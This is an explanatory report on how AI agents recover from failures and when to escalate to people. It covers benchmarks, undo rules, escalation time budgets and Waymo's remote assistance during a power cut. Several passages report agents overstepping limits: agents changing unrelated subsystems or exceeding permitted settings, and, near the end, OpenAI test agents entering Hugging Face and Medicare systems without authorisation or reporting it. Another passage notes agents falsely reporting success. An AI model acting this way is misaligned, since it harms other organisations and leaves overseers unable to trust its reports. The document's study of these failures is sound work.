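Like the Princeton safety score, an average damage rate can hide rare but severe cases. A rate of 5.2% could mean that most repairs slow down one or two minor services, or that one repair in 20 takes down every service.

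More capable models still do damage while repairing systems. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 3,000 trials on 20 tasks. An agent passed only if the service recovered under continuing traffic and the repair met separate safety checks. These checks covered protected data, the permitted scope of changes, and whether the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the fault.

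In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but only 966 of these runs passed, and 329 failed a safety check. In 38 of those 329, the agent corrected a limit on database connections and then raised it past the permitted maximum. Across all the trials, there were 1,948 failures. In 448 of them, the agent changed a setting in a way the task did not permit, and in at least 261 of those 448 it changed a subsystem other than the faulty one.

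Agents that made no further changes after completing the reference repair passed 70% of the time, while those that kept making changes passed 53% of the time. The gap may arise because further changes are more common on harder tasks, but further changes also give an agent more chances to undo its own work.

Some repairs work only briefly. Fu and colleagues found 782 failures in which the change was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. GuardedAct's three health checks take about half a minute, so they could miss a repair that fails later. Restarting a service with a memory leak, for example, frees the memory, and the service can pass every check before the leak fills it again.

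### How much of the recovery was automatic

GuardedAct sent 35% of its actions to a person, so its 87.4% recovery rate doesn't measure automatic recovery alone. If each trial involved one action, 65% of trials ran without a person. Automatic recoveries would then make up between 52.4% of all trials (if every reviewed repair succeeded) and 65% (if every unreviewed one did). The version with restricted actions and no sandbox recovered 78% of trials without human help. The sandbox and gate may therefore reduce damage and make better use of reviewers without increasing automatic recovery.

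The recovery times also seem to leave out the reviewers' time. GuardedAct took 8.8 seconds longer on average than the version without a sandbox, and the sandbox alone accounts for 8.2 seconds per action. That leaves almost no time for a person to read and approve a third of the repairs. Cai and colleagues don't explain how they simulated human review. If each of those repairs waited five minutes for an answer, the average would rise by 105 seconds, and none of them would meet the five-minute limit for recovery.

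Operators can change the gate's threshold. As the researchers raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of actions sent to a person grew from 5% to 80%, recovery fell from 94% to 65%, and what the paper calls the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%. These results are hard to reconcile with another test in the paper, where removing the gate lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points. A threshold of 0.3 stops so few actions that it is almost the same as having no gate, yet it gave the highest recovery. The paper also reports a harm rate below 4% around the default threshold, where collateral damage is 5.2%, but doesn't explain how the two measures differ. The direction of the trade-off is plausible, but the exact figures need independent confirmation.

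The experiment covers one application and five faults, and it assumes that the dependency map is complete and the diagnosis is correct. A repair to the wrong service could look harmless in the sandbox and run automatically. Even a correct diagnosis often leads to a bad repair. In 302 incidents compiled for *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026), the strongest systems identified the faulty service 91.4% to 99.7% of the time but chose a valid repair only 36.8% to 60.3% of the time.

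### STRATUS and the no-regression rule

A simulation is only as good as its model of the real system. STRATUS, an earlier repair system, makes its changes on the live system and reverses them if they make things worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, call the rule transactional no-regression. It relies on a single severity score:

severity = *w*₁ × active alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

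The weights are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Before each attempt, STRATUS locks the system so that only one agent can change it, and records its state and severity. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. STRATUS keeps the changes unless severity has risen. If it has, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest, and the repair agent can try another plan. In one example from the paper, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

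The rule works only if STRATUS can undo every command exactly. It therefore blocks some destructive commands and replaces others with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes to an application's own data and effects on outside systems remain difficult to undo perfectly.

Customers may still experience the damage, because they keep using the service during each attempt and the guarantee covers only the system's state before and after it. In the example, they would face a severity of 30 until the undo finished. The rule also allows a repair that clears one alert and causes another of equal weight. GuardedAct's sandbox can catch a harmful repair before any customer notices, provided the simulation is accurate. An operator could use both methods, since STRATUS would catch some of the damage that a simulation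 missed.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark. It solved 3 when it could retry but not undo its changes, and 2 when it had only one attempt. This is fairly good evidence that failed repairs make later ones harder, although with only 13 problems, each one changes the success rate by almost eight percentage points.

On another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems with or without undo. In eight problems, restarting a pod removed the injected fault, so the agent could clear the alert without fixing a lasting defect. Chen and colleagues warn that restarts may not fix real faults such as wrong configurations.

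*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team that includes several of STRATUS's developers, tested STRATUS again on 90 problems with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures, the highest rate in the study, which the researchers attribute to undo and retry. But Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model, repaired 75.6%. When the researchers added unrelated disturbances, STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code was almost unchanged at 76.3%. Undo may therefore matter less with a stronger model, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

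### Recovery time and new model calls

Safe retries take time. On AIOpsLab, STRATUS with GPT-4o took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 seconds when it had only one attempt. It retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems, and each new plan required more calls to the model.

Some repairs don't need a model. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a router that follows a map of an agent's tools and their possible substitutes. A developer draws the map in advance and gives each route a cost. If the payment company Stripe and the email service both fail, the router marks their routes as unusable and picks the lowest-cost route that remains, perhaps through the payment company Razorpay and a text message. It calls the model only if no route is left.

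Bholani compared the router with a ReAct agent, which calls the model at every step, and with a fixed workflow that had backups for single failures. The router and the ReAct agent both handled all 19 scenarios correctly, but the router made 9 model calls and the ReAct agent made 123. The router recovered from 13 failures without calling the model. The fixed workflow failed silently in three scenarios where several tools were down. In one of them, it issued a refund and finished normally, although it had no working way to notify the customer.

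These tests simulated all the tools and the model, so they measured the number of calls but not real delays. Bholani estimates that the router takes under a millisecond to reroute, and that a model-based recovery takes 1 to 2.5 seconds, assuming three to five calls of 300 to 500 milliseconds each.

| System | Time | What it includes | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing router | Under 1 millisecond | Finding another route | Estimate |
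| ReAct agent | 1 to 2.5 seconds | Model calls to find and use another tool | Estimate |
| GuardedAct | 61.4 seconds | Return to health, with a sandbox trial | Measured, apparently without review time |
| STRATUS with GPT-4o | 812 seconds | Whole attempt at a problem, including retries | Measured |

The router's advantage comes partly from having an easier problem, because it switches to a known substitute while GuardedAct and STRATUS have to repair the broken service. The router's estimate also leaves out the time needed to notice the failure and run the substitute. If the agent waits five seconds for a request to time out, the customer will barely notice whether the next decision takes a millisecond or two seconds.

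Bholani also projects that a company with 10,000 tasks a day would save about 17 minutes of recovery time daily, assuming that 5% of tasks have a tool failure and each model-based recovery takes two seconds. That time is spread over 500 tasks, so each customer would save only two seconds. Fewer model calls and fewer silent failures are better reasons to use the router.

Fast rerouting can also cause damage. If Stripe issues a refund but the confirmation is lost, the router treats the timeout as a failure and may send a second refund through Razorpay. An idempotency key wouldn't help, because Razorpay has no record of the request to Stripe. The scenarios covered only tools that were fully down, so they didn't test this. For payments, the router would need to confirm the outcome with the first provider before switching to the second, even if that takes much longer than a millisecond.

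## ReInBench and how long to wait before calling a person

Agents often correct their own errors within a few steps, so a person who steps in immediately may be wasting effort. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) used ReInBench, their October dataset of 1,259 agent runs and 1,403 errors, to measure how often this happens. The agents corrected 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks without outside help.

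These figures are not automatic recovery shares, which count failures. Some of the errors would never have caused a failure, and some runs failed even though the agent corrected every error.

### How the researchers annotated errors

The researchers labelled up to three points for each error in existing records of agent runs. Onset is the step where the error first occurs. Recognition is the first step where the agent acknowledges the error or clearly tries to correct it. Recovery is the first step where the record shows that the problem is gone. In one run, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, and typed "SEA" into the address bar at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's page at step 8.

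Of the 725 recoveries, 172 had no visible moment of recognition. For example, an agent that keeps switching between two product pages may eventually just choose the right product.

Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, annotated the runs independently. Three researchers then checked every annotation. Where the models' labels differed, the researchers re-examined the whole run together until they reached consensus. They could see these labels while checking, which may have influenced their judgement.

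### How often and how quickly agents recovered

| Tasks | Model | Runs | Errors | Corrected | Uncorrected errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Desktop | Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |
| Web | GPT-5 | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 49 |

Kimi K2.5 corrected a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors and left slightly fewer uncorrected per run. An operator who compared only recovery percentages would choose the slightly worse model.

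The gap between desktop and web tasks is hard to interpret because the web runs used a different model and harness. The web runs' records also have no screenshots, so the researchers may have been unable to confirm some recoveries.

All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the web runs date from August 2025. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8%. Newer models may do better, but their remaining errors could be harder to correct.

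Most recoveries were quick. The median time from onset to recovery was two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. In desktop tasks with a visible moment of recognition, 73.3% of recoveries came within two steps of that moment.

The 73.3% covers only errors that the agent eventually corrected, so it isn't the chance that a newly recognised error will be corrected. The medians allow a rough estimate of that chance for desktop errors in general. At least half of the 600 desktop recoveries that the researchers could time took no more than two steps, so at least 300 of all 1,202 desktop errors, or about a quarter, were corrected within two steps. Of the errors that remained after two steps, at most 40% were ever corrected.

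### Corrected errors and finished tasks

Duan and colleagues also checked whether the agents finished their tasks in the 727 runs with at least one error. Agents finished 60.0% of the tasks when they corrected every error, 18.0% when they corrected some, and 20.6% when they corrected none.

The agent still failed the task in 40% of the runs where it corrected every annotated error. It completed the task in about a fifth of the runs where it corrected none, so calling a person about those errors might not have been necessary. Recovery is associated with success, but this doesn't prove that recovery causes success, because easier tasks probably make both more likely.

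After correcting one error, agents corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The researchers suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But some types of error may be easier to correct than others. The method also pairs each corrected error with every later one in the run, so a few runs with many similar errors could account for much of the result.

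### Predicting which errors will clear

The researchers built a predictor called ReCoF. When the agent makes an error, ReCoF estimates whether the agent will correct it. ReCoF receives the task and up to five recent steps, including any screenshots. It combines classifiers trained on earlier errors with a language model's prediction.

The test covered 238 desktop errors, of which 94 never cleared. The published scores imply that ReCoF would flag about 95 errors as needing help, about 65 correctly and 30 as false alarms. That is much better than calling a person 238 times, but about 29 of the errors that never cleared, nearly a third, would get no immediate help. Simply asking a language model for a prediction did almost as well for Claude Sonnet 4.5. ReCoF's lead in macro-F1, a combined score for both outcomes, was 1.3 points for that model, 4.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.3 for Kimi K2.5.

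The test also gave ReCoF the exact step where each error occurred. In real work, a monitor would first have to detect the errors, and it would miss some.

Intervening can lower an agent's success rate even when failure predictions are accurate. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, used a failure predictor that ranked a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or sent the agent a warning. On a set of research questions, one model's success rate fell from 64.0% to at best 38.5%, because the interruptions ruined runs that would have succeeded.

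Whether interruptions help overall depends on how often the agent fails without them:

break-even failure rate = disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

In a pilot with simulated household tasks, interruptions rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed and ruined 56% of those that would have succeeded. At those rates, interrupting raises overall success only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 82% of the time (0.56/0.68). The agent failed about 89% of the time without help, and in the full test interruptions raised success by 2.8 points. A person would probably do less harm than these automatic corrections, but an operator should measure that in a pilot too.

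### A rule for waiting one more step

Suppose an agent has made an error and the operator can either call a person now or give the agent one more step. Let *h* be the chance that the error clears in that step, *c* the cost of calling a person, and *d* the cost of the delay. Calling now costs *c*. Waiting costs *d*, plus *c* if the error doesn't clear, so its expected cost is *d* + (1 − *h*)*c*. Waiting is cheaper when:

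*h* × *c* > *d*

If *h* is 0.3 and *c* is $20, waiting is worth $6. The operator should wait if another step costs $2 and call a person if it costs $8.

The cost of calling a person is fairly easy to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. Twenty minutes at $60 an hour comes to $20, though the true cost is higher if the call delays other cases in the queue.

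ReInBench gives a rough value for *h*. If at least a quarter of desktop errors clear within two steps, *h* averages at least 13% per step, and waiting for each of those steps is worth at least $2.70 when a call costs $20. After those two steps, at most 40% of the errors still open will ever clear. If those recoveries were spread evenly over the next 20 steps, *h* would be about 2.5% and waiting one step would be worth 50 cents. For agents like these, waiting two or three steps seems reasonable, and waiting much longer makes sense only if delay costs almost nothing.

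Steps also have to fit within the escalation time budget, which is measured in minutes. If the operator allows ten minutes to detect a failure and each step takes 20 seconds, two extra steps use 40 seconds. If each step runs a five-minute test suite, two extra steps use all ten minutes.

An irreversible next action justifies escalating at once, because *d* then includes the harm the action could do. A 5% chance of sending a wrong payment of $500 adds $25 to *d*, far more than the $6 that waiting is worth. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a threshold for this kind of decision:

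minimum confidence to act = 1 − cost of escalating / cost of an error

For the $500 payment and the $20 call, the agent should act only if it is at least 96% likely to be right. An agent with an open error will rarely reach that level.

The harness should do this calculation, because models apply such thresholds inconsistently. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals. Some models usually acted even when they were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, while others usually escalated even at 90% accuracy. When told that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice by that measure 63.9% of the time, up only slightly from 62.0%. When it also used extended reasoning, it did so 78.8% of the time.

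Looking only one step ahead can also lead an operator to call too early. Suppose an agent needs three steps to reload a page, with no chance of recovery in the first two and a 90% chance in the third. If each step costs $1, an operator following the rule would call immediately. But waiting for all three steps has an expected cost of $3 + 0.1 × $20, or $5, which is much less than the $20 cost of calling immediately.

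Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, avoids this problem by calculating backwards from the last possible step. The method is for an agent that can hand its work to a stronger model, but the same logic applies to handing it to a person. Shaikh also proves that the extra loss from bad decisions depends on how accurate the probability estimates are, and argues that improving the estimates matters more than refining the decision rule. The test with real models used a constant threshold, so it did not test the backward calculation.

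### Recovery budgets

The waiting rule depends on an estimate of *h* that may be wrong, so an operator also needs a fixed limit. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) call this a recovery budget in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*. It limits the number of attempts, the time, the cost and the "recovery depth", presumably the number of repairs that may follow from one another. Failed attempts also use up the budget. When it runs out, the software returns a partial result if that is safe, and otherwise escalates or stops.

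Within the budget, the software chooses an action according to the type of failure:

| Failure | What to try | When to escalate or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool times out or is unavailable | Retry after a pause, use an equivalent tool, or plan around it | Timeouts continue, or there is no substitute |
| Invalid request to a tool | Correct the request | The request is still invalid |
| Incomplete or unreadable output | Request a corrected output or use another tool | The output is still invalid |
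| Wrong tool | Replan the step with another tool | The agent keeps choosing badly |
| Outdated or missing information | Search again or use another source | The evidence is still insufficient |
| Contradictory evidence | Check an independent source or ask for clarification | The budget doesn't allow further checks |
| Answer fails verification | Find supporting evidence and rewrite the answer | The answer still fails |
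| Loop without progress | End the loop and replan from a stable checkpoint | The budget runs out |

Suresh Babu and Agrawal compared this method with two simpler ones on 100 synthetic tasks with injected faults, giving each method the same number of recovery attempts.

| Success rate by method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action chosen by failure type | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
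| Replan everything | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

In this test, one targeted attempt does about as well as two plain retries. With five attempts, the choice of action hardly matters. However, the benchmark may overstate how well plain retries work, because the software draws new faults for each attempt, while a real outage could make all five attempts fail.

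The researchers also tested faults in which a tool returned a plausible but wrong answer. Without a verifier, the methods passed on wrong answers in 13.2% to 17.6% of completed runs. With a verifier, the targeted method passed on none, but the verifier used the benchmark's own success criteria, which an operator won't have for most real tasks. In a small trial with a live model, all three methods completed every task.

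Suresh Babu and Agrawal recommend stronger checks and possibly human confirmation for purchases, account changes and other irreversible actions. They did not test those safeguards.

### A fixed order of retry, patch and replan

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Hu, 2026) proposes a stricter design. When a step fails, the software must first retry it, then "patch" it by changing its settings, and only then replan the whole task. The software rejects requests to skip ahead in this order. The fixed order is meant to stop agents from replanning repeatedly without making progress, and it leaves a record that people can follow. Actions that change outside systems get fewer retries. The paper presents only a design, with no working system or experimental results.

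The fixed order wastes time when the cause is obvious. If the plan left out a step that a later step depends on, retrying or changing the settings won't add it. In the waiting rule, *h* is close to zero for both, so neither is worth any delay. Choosing by failure type lets the software replan immediately, but it relies on a correct diagnosis. When Suresh Babu and Agrawal removed the diagnosis from their system, success fell from 99.3% to 95.7%. They didn't measure what happens when the diagnosis is wrong, and a fixed order might do better in that case.

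Hu's design also sets a time limit on every step and on every wait for a person, so an operator can calculate the longest possible delay. A step with a two-minute limit and two retries can run for six minutes, and waiting up to 30 minutes for a person brings the maximum to 36. When that wait expires, the software cancels the step, but the failure remains unresolved and the escalation time budget keeps running.

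## Robotaxi remote assistance and the limits of human response

A limit on how long an agent waits for a person is useful only if somebody is free to answer. Companies that run AI agents publish little about how their staff handle requests for help, but robotaxi companies have had to answer questions from regulators and a US senator. Their driverless cars are probably the best-documented fleet of AI systems that request help from people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars requested help at about the same time, and some blocked streets while they waited.

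### What Waymo's remote staff do

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote assistant. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), the questions range from whether the car is clean to how to get around an obstacle. The assistant gives advice, which the software can follow or reject. The exchange usually lasts seconds, and the assistant then takes the next request from any car.

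In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. About half of the assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines. A specially trained American team handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

One person can cover 43 cars only if the cars rarely need help at the same moment. In its letter, Waymo says that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds" and that the software resolves the vast majority of its own questions before anybody answers. Markey also asked for worst-case delays, but Waymo gave only the median time for data to travel one way, about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Waymo treats the number of requests as confidential. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026)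 reports that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often their staff help.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the state's transport regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to a company statement in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for an answer.

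The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the city's account, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights fail, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
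| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | Emergency staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service; emergency staff call again to ask when a crew will reach the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

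Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve the car, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Waymo says some of the stops happened away from dark traffic lights, because congestion and other drivers also held up its cars.

At two minutes each, the stops add up to at least 53 hours, but the total could be far higher. The regulator had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo didn't say in its filing, and it again declined to say at a city hearing in March 2026. The company gives the regulator more detailed data but claims confidentiality, so the city can't see it.

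The city's records show that the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late and that a Waymo car held up one public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's first-responder hotline, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. The average call took about five minutes, so Waymo could have met a ten-minute target for the average call that afternoon even though one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

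SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that its records probably miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Reports peaked after Waymo suspended the service, probably because the suspension stopped new rides but left hundreds of cars on the streets, some of which still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot.

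Outside experts have suggested that poor management made the delays worse. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, who called the disruption an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that Waymo may have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than it could handle. Some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars. If the car at the front of such a jam is twentieth in the queue, answering the first 19 requests may not get any cars moving. Waymo has not published its staffing for that evening or its waiting times, so outsiders can't tell whether it had too few assistants or used them badly.

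### What Waymo changed

Waymo's filing describes two fixes. An alert now warns staff when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can react sooner. Staff can mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions they send. The company also announced a software update that would let cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives said they had added training for hotline staff and a triage system. They would not say when the company would increase its capacity to respond.

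Reducing the number of requests is sensible because it helps every car at once and takes effect immediately, but the blackout fixes address only one cause. After an earthquake, the cars might need help with rubble, closed roads or people directing traffic by hand, and marking a region as dark would not resolve those requests. Waymo also had an earlier warning about its hotline. During another emergency on 8 June 2025, city dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

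Waymo and city officials agreed at the hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars. An operator of software agents can make a similar mistake by assuming that a customer's staff or a supplier's help desk will be free to fix the agents' failures, when those people may be dealing with the same outage.

### UN Regulation 157 as a written time budget

Waymo's cars had no published limit on how long they could wait for an answer. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets such limits for a different kind of vehicle, one with a driver who can take over. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. If the system can't continue, the regulation prescribes a sequence:

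1. The system asks the driver to take over as soon as it detects an unexpected problem. It keeps driving in the meantime.
2. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must intensify the warning within 4 seconds of the first request.
3. If there is still no response, the system starts an automatic stop, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the first request. It switches on the hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

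After a severe failure of the car or the system, the automatic stop may begin immediately.

A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal limit, takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. If the car keeps its speed during the warning, it therefore needs at least 19 seconds and about 520 metres to stop after the first request. The system has to detect most problems well before the car reaches them.

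The 10 seconds are a minimum that gives the driver time to react. An operator of software agents usually needs a maximum instead. Regulation 157 sets one for events the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there.

The system must also check that a driver is available before it needs one. At least two signs, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, must have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise the system gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the system asks the driver to take over. An operator could likewise have the harness confirm that somebody is on call before an agent starts a risky job.

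The limits above come from the version of Regulation 157 that took effect in January 2023, which raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The Council of the EU lists the regulation among those proposed for amendment in June 2026, so manufacturers should check the latest text. That month, the responsible UN body adopted a new regulation, No. 185, for automated driving systems, including fully driverless vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the new regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests and more on monitoring vehicles in service, the company's safety management, and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. This approach is more flexible, but outsiders may find it harder to check than a limit in seconds.

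### The five stages of an escalation

Both examples fit a budget with five stages. The clock starts when the failure begins, and each stage starts when the previous one ends. (Legal deadlines for reporting an incident run on separate clocks.)

| Stage | Ends when | Driver under Regulation 157 | Waymo car at a dark traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The system or a monitor recognises the problem | The system recognises that it can't continue | The software recognises that it needs confirmation |
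| Notification | The request reaches the people who can help | The warning starts at once and intensifies within 4 seconds | The data take about 0.15 to 0.25 seconds to arrive |
| Acknowledgement | A person takes the case | The driver takes hold of the wheel | An assistant becomes free |
| Diagnosis | That person understands the problem | The driver looks at the road | The assistant checks the junction |
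| Action | The result is correct | The driver steers, or the car stops automatically | The car drives on, or a crew collects it |

Setting a separate time limit for each stage of a response helps show where delays occur. Markey's report compares companies by the delay in transmitting data, which averages between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way. This delay matters if it leaves an assistant looking at an outdated picture of the road. But stops in San Francisco were counted only if they lasted at least 120 seconds, so transmission can explain almost none of the waiting there. Waymo's account suggests that the delay was in acknowledging requests, the stage that depends most on how many other requests are waiting.

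A fast answer can also be wrong. Markey's report cites a federal investigation of an incident in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The action stage should therefore end only when a person or a system has checked the result.

Stage limits need to be stricter than the overall target. If each of the five stages meets its limit 95% of the time and the misses are independent, all five do so in only 77% of cases (0.95⁵). Some of the other cases will still finish in time because a quick stage makes up for a slow one. But the misses are not independent when staff are overloaded, because the same shortage delays every request.

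### When requests triple for an hour

Suppose a company runs 1,000 software agents that together send 500 requests for help an hour. Each request takes a person an average of six minutes, so one person can handle ten an hour and 55 people can handle 550. On an ordinary day, if requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average wait is about half a minute, according to a standard queueing formula.

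Then a payment provider has an outage, and requests triple for one hour before returning to normal. The staff receive 1,500 requests and handle 550:

backlog = 1,500 − 550 = 950 requests

After the outage, 500 new requests still arrive every hour, so the staff have spare capacity for only 50 old ones:

time to clear the backlog = 950 / (550 − 500) = 19 hours

If the staff answer requests in order of arrival, a request sent at the end of the outage waits 950/550 hours, or about 1 hour and 44 minutes. Ten hours after the provider recovers, a new request still waits about 49 minutes. In practice, some agents would solve their own problems and withdraw their requests, as Waymo's cars often do, which would shorten the queue, but any agents that sent repeated requests while waiting would lengthen it.

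The company's monthly report could hide this. The average wait over 30 days would still be about two minutes. About 9,900 requests would have waited more than ten minutes during the outage and its aftermath, but these are less than 3% of the month's 361,000 requests, so the company would comfortably meet a target of answering 95% within ten minutes.

A limit therefore has to cover the slowest cases during a correlated failure, in which a single cause makes many agents fail at once. The mean, or even a monthly percentile, mostly measures ordinary days. Power cuts are not rare. "California loses power all the time," the robotics researcher Missy Cummings says in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

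Hiring enough people for the worst hour would be expensive. To keep the longest wait in this example to 15 minutes, the company would need 120 people on duty, who would be busy only 42% of the time on an ordinary day. There are cheaper ways to shorten the queue:

| Response once the outage ends | Spare capacity per hour | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 requests | 19 hours |
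| Pause 100 agents | 100 requests | 9 hours 30 minutes |
| Pause 500 agents | 300 requests | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Call in 55 more people | 600 requests | 1 hour 35 minutes |

Pausing agents stops useful work, but robotaxi companies already do something similar. According to its letter to Markey, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or move work to another centre.

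Grouping requests could prevent the backlog. If the 1,000 extra requests all come from the payment outage, one person may be able to settle them all with a single decision, leaving the usual 500 for everyone else. Waymo's blackout marking works roughly this way. A wrong decision would also reach every agent at once, so it may be safer to try each decision on a few agents first.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

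None of these measures guarantees a reply, so the system also needs a safe way to carry on or stop without one. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks would perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if they got no reply. A parked truck can usually wait for hours without the situation getting worse.

Stopping is not always safe, even for a car. Smith distinguishes a vehicle that reaches a safe resting state from one that pauses in an active lane. The Waymo car in front of the ambulance was stationary, but the harm grew with every minute it stayed there.

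Unlike a car that can pull onto the hard shoulder, a software agent often has no safe place to stop and wait for help. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database format and stops halfway to ask a question. The company's old software can't read the converted records, and its new software can't read the rest. If the migration also locks the database, every customer has to wait until someone answers. Reversing the work may be impossible if new orders have arrived in the meantime. A payment can also stop halfway, with the money taken but no order recorded. In UndoBench, partly completed changes were the hardest to repair.

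For work like this, the agent should ask its questions before it starts the step it can't safely interrupt. The harness can first check permissions, make a backup and confirm that a person is available. It can also divide a migration into batches that each leave the database usable, so the agent can stop between them. If the operator can't divide the work, the escalation time budget has to be shorter than the time customers can tolerate the half-finished state.

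Waymo's staffing ratio doesn't transfer to AI agents either. Its assistants mostly answer narrow questions in seconds, while a person who takes over a failed migration may need an hour just to find out which records have changed. If 43 cars each sent one request an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, an assistant would be busy for less than 22 minutes of every hour. If 43 agents each had one failed migration a day, diagnosis at an hour each would take 43 hours of work a day.

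The cars in San Francisco also sent a request when they were unsure. A software agent that has misread an instruction may instead report success, so no request enters the queue. A company with short waiting times may therefore have enough staff, or its agents may be failing without asking for help.

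## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents and the time taken to report them

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems without asking for help or reporting a problem. On 18 June, an agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Between 11 and 13 July, other agents entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI notified Hugging Face roughly nine days after the intrusion began, and the Australian government after 83 days.

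In both cases, agents looking for answers during an internal test exceeded their authorised access and reached another organisation's non-public data. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

### The Hugging Face timeline

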